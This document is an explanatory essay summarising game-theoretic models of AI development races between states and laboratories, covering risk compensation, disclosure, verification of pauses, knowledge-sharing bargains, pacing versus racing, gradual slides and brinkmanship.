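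A gap between two states can greatly increase the risk of disaster. In one slow race that the paper charts, a state's strongest version carries an 11 percent risk of disaster per attempt, and a better-understood one carries 1 percent. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of learning more. This example also assumes that the level-1 version fizzles 86 percent of the time and the level-2 version 75 percent. At an enmity of 0.95, the laggard gambles, and the race ends in disaster about 41 percent of the time. At the same enmity, two states that both start at level 2 use the weaker, safer version, and the risk is about 7 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7 percent with or without a gap.

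In the hostile race, the laggard accepts an 11 percent chance of disaster for a 3 percent chance of victory. This gamble makes sense only because, at an enmity of 0.95, defeat is almost as bad for the laggard as disaster. Such a laggard can also make the leader more reckless, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind also took more risks.

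Other countries could in principle make a hostile race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are wary of recommending either. They prefer reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

### How safer technology can make a race riskier

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. As an example between states, suppose two rivals are both at level 2, with an enmity of 0.3. The other numbers come from another of the paper's charts. The weaker version has a 5 percent risk of disaster and fizzles half the time, the strongest fizzles 5 percent of the time, and each state has a 25 percent chance per period of reaching level 3.

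If the strongest version carries a 22 percent risk of disaster, both states can settle on the weaker one. Each then expects to lose 0.224, but would expect to lose 0.234 if it alone switched to the strongest version. The race ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time.

Now suppose researchers reduce the strongest version's risk to 18 percent. A state that switches alone expects to lose only 0.194, so both states give up their restraint and deploy the strongest version. The overall risk rises to 19 percent.

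| Risk of the strongest version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% (both use the weaker version) | 23% (both use the strongest) |
| 18% | 19% (both use the strongest) | 19% (both use the strongest) |
| 8% | 8% (both use the strongest) | 8% (both use the strongest) |

Further improvements help, but the race becomes safer than it was at the start only when the strongest version's own risk has fallen to about 8 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, both states use the strongest version in every row, so neither is holding back to begin with and every improvement helps. A modest safety discovery is therefore more likely to make the race more dangerous between mild rivals than between bitter ones.

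When one state starts ahead, the overall risk jumps twice as the strongest version's risk falls, first below about 20 percent and then below about 17 percent. Catching up is also dangerous in this milder race. When the strongest version's risk is 22 percent, both states wait while one is ahead, and the overall risk is about 4 percent. If the laggard catches up, both deploy and the overall risk rises to 9 percent.

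All this assumes that the states find the safest equilibrium. At 22 percent and an enmity of 0.3 there is a second equilibrium, in which both deploy the strongest version, and states stuck there would gain from every improvement. Risk compensation is therefore a problem mainly where states are holding back a stronger version. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the example of fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had refrained from fielding as of 2022 for fear of horrific mistakes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less potent version safer so that states choose it instead.

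### What each state knows

Both states in that model know who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. Their results depend on m, which measures how decisive a small lead in performance is.

Consider two states that know they are equally capable. They face the same trade-off as the teams of Armstrong and colleagues, except that trimming the safety level s by a small amount ε now raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. The expected gain, mεse/4, equals the expected loss, ε/2, at

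$$s = \frac{2}{me}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both take every precaution at m = 2. The chance of disaster is 26 percent at m = 3, 63 percent at m = 6 and 78 percent at m = 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous for this reason: a cut corner is more likely to change who wins.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it later tested one despite some physicists' fear of igniting the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have raised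 the stakes even without progress in the physics.

The effect of disclosure is easiest to calculate when the better performer always wins. A state that knows only its own capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead divided by e. Neither level can exceed 1, and in both cases the more capable state wins. With an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is:

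| Capabilities of the two states | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.6 | 16% | 0% |
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 16% | 89% |

A leader that can't see its rival's progress behaves the same way whether the race is lopsided or close. Disclosure makes a lopsided race safer, because the leader learns that it can take every precaution and still win, but it makes a close race more dangerous, because each state learns that giving up a little safety could decide the outcome.

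If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average risk is 38 percent when both states' capabilities are public and 30 percent when each state knows only its own. The risk is zero when neither state knows even its own capability, because a state that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. In this model, a state never makes the race safer by learning its own position.

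In less decisive races, public information becomes safer than private information. Rivals who know they are closely matched have the most to gain from cutting corners, so they respond most strongly when doing so does less to improve their chances of winning. With private information, the danger comes largely from weak states that suspect they are behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as races become less decisive. In the main example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer below about m = 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent.

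Emery-Xu and colleagues match each combination with a historical case.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

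On this reading, honest disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after the mistake was known. Building a bigger arsenal also differs from skipping a safety test. The South African case is an even weaker test of the theory, because it is hard to say whom South Africa was racing.

The model has so far assumed that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the loser's can too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. Suppose neither state knows its own capability, the better performer always wins, and the other numbers are the same as in the main example. The risk of disaster is then 20 percent if only the winner's precautions count, and 56 percent if both states' precautions count equally. This matters for AI because a state that comes second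 would probably deploy its systems anyway.

Secrecy looks worse when a race continues over time. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can match.

A laboratory can also reveal its progress unintentionally when it issues a safety warning. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish it so that others can prepare. The warning makes racing look more dangerous, but it also gives a rival a reason to speed up, because it suggests that the laboratory has made progress.

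In many cases, the rival speeds up only some of the time after a warning. If it always did, the most advanced laboratories, which have the most to lose, would keep quiet more often, and warnings would come mostly from laboratories that are not worth chasing. Rewarding laboratories for reporting produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to set off a chase. Even so, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the risk overall. It is unclear whether this applies to states, since a government may also warn to slow a rival down.

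### Time to answer a secret advance

An agreement to stop racing depends on whether each state could catch the other cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time two countries would have if they paused their work on AI capability. The follower starts six months behind but would need about 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. About four-fifths of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source shrinks as the gap closes.

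The 12 months the follower would need to overtake in secret shrink during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of compliance the follower could overtake in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7.

Inspectors don't have to be very good to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1 if it is caught in time and the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time therefore makes cheating and complying equally attractive. But as the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for more and more monitoring to keep the chance at 32 percent. After about 19 months, the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, and monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

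More similar countries have less time. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it could overtake in 4.4 months, and the agreement could never start at the same monitoring cost. Halving the cost of inspections extends the time in the main example to about 32 months. If both countries make a verified commitment to the same amount of safety research, the time extends to about 25 months, because restraint becomes safer and so worth more. Gan assumes that this research makes only the agreement safer. In practice, a country that broke the agreement would keep what it had learned and might then be more willing to race, as in risk compensation.

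The number of months depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, though in the main example a leader that resumed work on schedule would still finish first. The response time shrinks as long as computing power keeps growing, whatever the payoffs.

Restraint by the leader alone can backfire. In Gan's simulations, one rule that caps the leader's risk at each moment cuts the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But the rule also slows the leader just before the end, when its AI is most capable, and the follower, whose safety work is weaker, catches up. The chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent.

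### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose offering knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

In one model, two states build up ordinary AI discoveries, any one of which may lead to transformative AI and end the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under a possible bargain, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently.

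The leader can pursue transformative AI unopposed, and the laggard keeps getting tested technology without paying for the research. Fewer accidents also happen, because only one state is experimenting.

Both accept the deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is too large, the leader has little to fear from a race and stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one example, where transformative AI takes ten discoveries on average, the deal holds only at a gap of two discoveries. The laggard breaks it at a gap of one, and the leader breaks it at three or more.

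It applies when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal. If they are very valuable, no gap works, because the leader won't share them and the laggard won't stop looking for them. AI already has many commercial and military uses, so the case in which the laggard simply gives up seems the least likely today.

Higher stakes can make a bargain easier. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept a bargain whatever the gap between the two states, but the leader would never share because it wouldn't fear a race enough.

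Sharing knowledge may persuade a laggard to stop its research when money would not. A laggard that takes money falls further behind every year, and eventually the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this and will restart its research before that point, so the leader has no reason to start paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. For some parameter values, this bargain holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. For others, it holds when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, provided the leader hands over something on a fixed schedule.

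Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft would have barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons without offering much in return. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected. The final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

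Historians disagree about whether the treaty was a trade of this kind, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek weapons. The comparison is also weakest for the case that matters most to AI policy, a bargain between the United States and China over transformative AI. The treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and many of the countries that agreed not to build them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. In a US-China bargain, the laggard would be a great power, and it would have to accept its main rival getting transformative AI first.

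## Models in which the danger grows with every step

In the models described so far, the danger depends mostly on how careless a competitor is when it deploys its technology or wins the race. A model of a gradual slide needs a danger that builds up as the rivals advance, and rivals who can see it building and change course at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes both.

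### A race against safety research

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so it can stop growing but cannot fall. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A racing firm therefore advances faster than safety research, while a pacing firm moves at speed g and keeps level with it. As in the formula given earlier, the hazard is zero up to the safety line and λ₀ + φ(D) at a distance D above it.

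Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Since α is larger than β and both are positive, each firm gains from its own progress, loses from its rival's, and gains on balance when both advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Each firm wants the largest expected total of future profits, discounted at a rate r.

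As an invented example, take a year as the unit of time and let r = 0.3, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5. A year of full-speed development then raises a firm's own profit by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 26 percent. If both firms pace forever, starting level with each other and with safety, the future is worth

$$V = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)} = \frac{1}{0.3 - 0.1} = 5$$

to each of them, or five years of current profit.

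### Three levels of danger

The simplest danger is a pure cliff, where the hazard jumps to λ₀ at the safety line and stays there. If both firms race forever, profits grow faster than under pacing, but the hazard works like extra discounting. The race is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ₀) to each firm, which is more than V if

$$\lambda_0 < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

In the example this cutoff is 0.1. Below it, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because a firm that races can always secure at least the value of a mutual race. Both firms prefer the race, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.05, for example, racing is worth 6.7 to each firm and pacing is worth 5, even though a disaster comes after 20 years on average. Firms that discount the future at 30 percent a year care little about profits 20 years away, and the model includes no other losses.

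Above 0.1 both firms prefer pacing, but they may not get it. Consider a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. By keeping level with safety, the leader avoids all danger for as long as its lead lasts, but it gives up that lead. Racing on is the better choice if

$$\lambda_0 < (1-g)\alpha$$

which is 0.25 in the example. This cutoff is higher because the leader now compares its own gain from speed with the danger, and the rival's progress will hurt it either way.

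| Hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.1 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 0.25 |

In the middle region the firms are in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that is level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. Racing at once is worth 0.345 per unit of its current profit rate. If it slows down until the rival catches up and the race then resumes, it gets 0.340. But if the rival will also slow down once the two are level, then by their formulas waiting is worth about 0.370. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

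Pacing in this model requires the leader to let its rival catch up completely, because a firm that is behind always races until it draws level. The threat of a permanent race could extend restraint in RAND's repeated game, but it does not lower the first cutoff here. The firms can already respond to each other instantly, and a permanent race is no punishment below the cutoff.

When the danger also rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make an endless race as bad as it is under the rising hazard. If R is the value of racing forever from the safety line, the effective hazard is 1/R − (r − α + β). On a pure cliff, it equals λ₀.

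### Why a cliff stops small steps and a slope may not

The model can also show how tempting a small step is, a calculation that Fudenberg and Koh do not make themselves. Suppose one firm races until it is a small distance ε above the safety line and then pauses until safety catches up, while its rival goes on pacing. On average the firm is ε/2 above the line. Its profit is therefore higher by a fraction of about αε/2, and the hazard averages about λ₀ + φ′(0)ε/2, where φ′(0) is the steepness of the slope at the line. A disaster would cost the firm V, so the overshoot pays if

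$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big(\alpha - \varphi'(0)V\big) > \lambda_0 V$$

On a pure cliff with λ₀ = 0.01, the right side is 0.05. The overshoot is worthwhile only if ε is above about 0.2, because a smaller step brings a smaller gain but the same jump in danger. An overshoot of 0.2 would take about five months of racing and five months of waiting.

Without a cliff, the right side is zero. The gain and the danger shrink together, so making the step smaller does not make it less attractive. In the example, even the smallest overshoot is worthwhile if φ′(0) is below 0.1.

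A cliff that deters small steps may not deter a large one. At λ₀ = 0.01, the firms are well inside the region where racing is the only equilibrium. An endless race is worth 9.1 to each firm, compared with 5 for pacing, so they would race past the cliff and keep going, even though they would not cross it in small steps.

The temptation to overshoot also depends on how fast the rival reacts. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races at once. It matches its rival's overshoot as it happens, which reduces the rival's gain per unit of height from α to α − β. On a pure slope, the smallest overshoot then benefits a firm only if the steepness is below 0.04. Longer races are still tempting on slightly steeper slopes, and solving the formulas numerically shows that pacing becomes an equilibrium at a steepness of about 0.053. Between 0.053 and 0.1, a firm therefore has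 reason to hold back if its rival reacts at once, but not if its rival never reacts.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in both cases, but it helps more on a cliff. As g approaches 1, both cutoffs for a pure cliff fall to zero, so almost any jump in danger rules out an endless race. On a pure slope, the cutoffs for steepness fall only to about 0.02 and 0.05 in the example, because safety research that nearly keeps up holds a racing firm close to the line, where a slope is hardly dangerous.

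Patience matters only on a slope, where the danger is greatest in the late stages of a race. A patient firm gives more weight to those stages and is therefore more willing to pace. On a pure cliff, the late stages are no more dangerous than the early ones, and neither cutoff depends on the discount rate.

Firms may also already be above the line, perhaps because safety research proved harder than they expected. Fudenberg and Koh show that two level firms turn back only if they are within a certain distance of the line. Beyond that distance, waiting for safety to catch up would take so long, and expose them to so much danger, that they prefer to race forever. In the example, on a cliff with a hazard of 0.15, the distance is about 0.5, which safety research would need a year to cover. Two firms that would have paced from the line could therefore drift 0.6 above it and never come back, without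 becoming more reckless.

This point of no return depends on φ being concave. If the danger kept growing by a larger proportion than the profits, as it might on Schelling's steepening slope, turning back could remain worthwhile at any point.

### When progress is hidden

AI firms use their newest models internally before releasing them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of length L between developing a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival. A firm that breaks away from pacing can therefore race unseen for time L and build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival responds.

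Below the first cutoff, pacing is impossible with any lag. Above the second, it can survive any lag, because the danger outweighs even a lead that the rival never notices in time. In between, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. For a pure cliff and the same invented numbers, their formulas give these limits:

| Hazard above the line | Distance beyond which level firms never turn back | Longest lag that pacing survives |
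|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.7 years |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | 4.6 years |

The distances assume that each firm sees the other's progress without a lag. If the lag is longer than the limit, both firms would prefer to pace, but each would gain by secretly racing. In this model, secrecy therefore causes a race that neither firm wants, which low danger alone does not do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

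A lag also makes a race harder to stop. With a lag, mutual racing is an equilibrium at any level of danger, at least under a weaker test based only on whether a firm would gain by changing its plan at the outset. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot lower the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival's models determine the hazard. The countries in RAND's game had the same problem.

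*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, gives another reason why monitoring matters. It assumes that a firm which stops cannot start again and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped, as if disaster lay at an unknown threshold and the technology remained safe to use just short of it. If the firms observe each other perfectly and it is common knowledge that both are rational, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, and at most as far as a single firm would if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. When monitoring is very noisy, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice and follow in time, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. If the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

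### Danger from having AI and danger from improving it

The two papers differ on what stopping achieves because they describe different dangers. The danger comes from moving forward in *Racing to Ruin*, but from being too far ahead of safety in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the second paper, firms that pause when they are already too far ahead therefore remain exposed until safety catches up.

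Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses two kinds of danger in a series of papers. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines *state hazard* as the danger from a model existing at a given level of capability, which builds up every month. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable model with unknown properties, so it builds up with every gain in capability. The 2 percent risk per skipped test in the earlier arithmetic was a step hazard.

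Slowing down by itself raises the total risk, because spreading the same steps over more months leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. Suppose a developer makes ten advances, each adding 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, while every month adds another 0.005. At one advance a month, the total is 0.15, which means a 14 percent chance of disaster. At one advance every two months, the total is 0.20, or an 18 percent chance.

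Safety research done in the meantime can make delay worthwhile. In Gan's main example, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later hazards by about 64 percent. If the developer in the example learned at that rate, both schedules would carry a risk of about 9 percent, with the slower one slightly safer. In Gan's model the benefit is larger, because the hazard rises with capability and delay leaves more time to learn before the most dangerous models exist.

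### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan applies this to the three competing AI labs in the 18-month race described earlier. The labs' computing power doubles every six months, and each lab divides its share among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Doubling the computing power for research on stronger models less than doubles its speed. But stronger models also speed up this research, and by the end of the race it runs ten times as fast as it would have at the start on the same chips.

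At full speed, the labs put half of their computing power into stronger models and 5 percent into safety. Most of the 75 percent risk of catastrophe comes late. The labs take about 15 months to cover the first half of the range of capability, with a risk of about 29 percent in that time. They cover the second half in the last three months, with a risk of about 65 percent if no catastrophe has happened by then.

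Each lab wants to arrive early because it discounts the future at 0.25 percent a month and because a head start improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent when all three are level. Starting from level, arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.75 percent of a lab's expected payoff, with 0.25 percent coming from discounting and 2.5 percent from better odds.

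A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing together. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. Under a common rule, every lab has the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff. Because the joint payoff includes all the hazard and the rule leaves the odds of winning unchanged, a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 points.

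| | Reduction in hazard needed for a month's delay | Share of computing power for stronger models | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts the full hazard of its research | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

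If the labs also put a quarter of their computing power into safety, the common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

How much of the race's added danger comes from the contest, rather than from labs ignoring part of the hazard, depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the labs already count the full hazard, removing the contest cuts the chance only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. Gan's figure of 65 percent is the average of these two shares. The order matters this much because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard demands three times as large a reduction in hazard in return for giving up its better odds in the contest.

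The common rule in the table would divert almost all computing power from stronger models for nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, it could lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent at best.

Better safety research loses some of its benefit because the labs respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. This is risk compensation again, though here it cancels only part of the improvement. It is one reason Gan does not expect the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, to slow the race.

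### What the figures rest on

Gan took the scenario's 18 months and 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50 percent research share himself. He then chose how much a head start improves a lab's odds so that racing labs would choose that share. Discounting and shared risk together can explain a required reduction of 0.75 points, but the assumed speed implies 8.3, so the contest has to account for the rest. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs race this fast and the danger is this great, but it does not measure how strong the contest is.

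At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so shared risk is the larger cause. The exercise stops working below about 12 percent, because labs would then put more than half of their computing power into stronger models even with no contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates should be lower than Gan's 75 percent because they do not assume a full-speed race, but they show that Gan's figure is far from a consensus.

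The calibration also fails if the race lasts less than about 13 months, and the median forecasts Gan cites for its length range from 9 to 18 months. In a short race, each month at a given capability is so dangerous that moving through quickly avoids a lot of exposure to risk. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed instead of refitting it, the labs still race at every length he tries, and the contest explains about the same share of the gap as before.

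The rate at which safety research reduces danger is probably the least well-supported number, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured it. If safety research did not reduce danger at all, delay would only add exposure, and even the common rule would be to go as fast as possible.

### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh say little about states, but they note that players who care about the wider losses from a disaster would find pacing easier to sustain. The firms in their model lose only profits, whereas a government would presumably also count the deaths of its citizens.

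To calculate the effect, we can add to their model a loss K that each state suffers if there is a disaster, measured in years of its current benefit from AI. With the invented numbers from before, both states prefer pacing to racing if K is above about 12 at a hazard of 0.05, or above about 127 at a hazard of 0.01. A government that takes catastrophe seriously could therefore prefer mutual restraint at levels of danger where the firms would race. One that doubts the danger, or counts only the benefits, would behave much like the firms.

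States may also care more than firms about relative position, which would put β closer to α. If β rises from 0.3 to 0.45 in the example, the first cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.025, because the rivals gain little when both race, while the second stays at 0.25. They would benefit from restraint over a wider range of danger, but their race would be just as hard to leave. By contrast, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity never makes a race safer.

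Gan adds a foreign rival to the takeoff model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, and the 69-month plan stops working. If the leading country's labs put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into stronger models, a racing follower that starts six months behind overtakes them in about 14 months. The leader's labs need to put in about 0.85 percent to stay ahead until the end. Even then, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 72 percent, mostly because the follower's own AI becomes dangerous in the meantime. The best constant share is 2.5 percent, with a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader could lower that chance to 41 percent by putting 5 percent into stronger models and 25 percent into safety.

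A leader can slow down at all because the follower relies on copying. Suppose the follower gains a units of capability a month from its own research and closes a fraction δ of the gap by learning from the leader. If the leader stops with a lead of G, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. If the follower copied nothing, a six-month lead would last only six months instead of about 12. Stronger security against copying therefore gives the leader more time. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of copying adds about three months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds just over one.

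A joint pause reduces the risk much more than restraint by one side. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. It falls to 27 percent if they first pause together for a year while continuing safety research, and to about 7 percent if they pause for two years. But these figures all assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening against its programme. If the second country completes its development instead, the race has a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and the two-year pause lowers it only to 79 percent. In that case, safety research in the second country matters almost as much as the pause.

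Gan calculates that an agreement could last about 19 months, assuming a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries comply and a 40 percent chance if both race. These risks are milder than those in the takeoff model, which puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than start racing again, so no amount of inspection could deter the follower. The threat to resume racing becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from about the sixth month to the tenth.

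Making the race less dangerous does not solve the problem. If a full-speed race carries a 25 percent risk, the threat to resume it is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth less, so at the same cost of monitoring the agreement would last only a few days.

Great danger has opposite effects in the two models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it rules out an endless race, because a leader would rather let its rival catch up than keep racing, and the two then advance at the same pace. In Gan's game, the same reluctance to race gives a rival a reason to cheat, because advancing in secret gives it a decisive advantage over the reluctant country.

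## How gradual risk-taking differs from the race to the bottom and from brinkmanship

In the models so far, states accept danger because it comes with something they want, usually a better chance of winning. In brinkmanship, a state seeks danger because it may frighten a rival into giving way. Gradual risk-taking can look like either to an outside observer.

| | Who chooses the risk | Why | What stops it |
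|---|---|---|---|
| **Race to the bottom** | Each state chooses how much safety to give up | To win, or to avoid losing | A further cut would cost the state more than it gains |
| **Gradual slide** | Each state chooses its next step, and nobody chooses the total | To keep up or get slightly ahead | A step that visibly costs more than it gains, or a limit that both respect |
| **Brinkmanship** | At least one state raises the risk on purpose | To make the other give way | One side yields, or disaster strikes |

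A race to the bottom can also be a gradual slide, since the first term describes where the rivals end up and the second describes how they get there. A slide can turn into brinkmanship if a state drifts into danger, notices that this frightens its rival, and starts to exploit that fear.

### Ten steps

In an invented example, two states can each take up to ten risky steps. Each step gives a state an advantage of 1 over its rival. A state's first step causes each side a loss of 0.2, its second a loss of 0.4, and its kth a loss of 0.2k.

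A state offered all ten steps at once would refuse, because it would gain 10 and lose 11. If it considers them one at a time, it takes the first four, because each gains it 1 and the losses are only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It stops before the fifth, where the loss would equal the gain. By then it has gained 4 and lost 2. But the rival reasons the same way, and its four steps cancel the first state's lead and add a loss of 2 for each side. Each state ends up 4 worse off than if neither had moved.

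The slide ends at four steps, the same number a state would choose in a one-shot race to the bottom, where it could take any number at once. The damage here therefore doesn't come from moving in small steps. Four steps is well short of the bottom itself, where both states have taken all ten steps and lost 22, and something other than small steps would have to push them further.

| | Steps each state takes | Loss to each state |
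|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | 4 | 4 |
| Each state sees only half the cost | 9 | 18 |
| Each step gains 0.1 more than the last | 8 | 14.4 |
| True costs discovered after seven irreversible steps | 7 | 11.2 |

Underestimating risks does the most harm in these examples. States may underestimate them because earlier steps went well, as NASA did before the shuttle *Challenger* was lost. The stakes could also grow as AI becomes more capable, because a lead would be worth more.

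Irreversibility matters mainly when states have made a mistake. If two states discovered the true costs after seven steps and could still go back, each would undo at least its last two steps on its own, which would cut the loss from 11.2 to 6. If their estimates had been accurate, each would have taken four steps and would not undo any of them alone, but irreversibility would still prevent them from agreeing to go back together. Going back removes only the danger of having the technology, because the states have already run the risk of developing it.

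Some steps toward reliance on AI may be hard to undo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose control of AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Companies and armies hand more decisions to AI because their competitors do. Eventually people lose the skills to take back control, and switching the systems off would wreck the economy or leave an army outmatched.

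### The threat that leaves something to chance

Brinkmanship began as an answer to a puzzle about nuclear weapons. If a state threatens to start a war that would destroy it too, nobody will believe the threat. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other can ignore it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the threat is much more convincing.

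Schelling describes brinkmanship as a threat that leaves something to chance, because the person making it doesn't fully control whether the disaster happens. His ideal version is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance each time of starting a total war. It keeps running until the opponent complies, and its owner cannot stop it. States have no such box, and they can't raise the risk just by announcing that it has gone from 2 to 7 percent. They have to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping the conflict under control.

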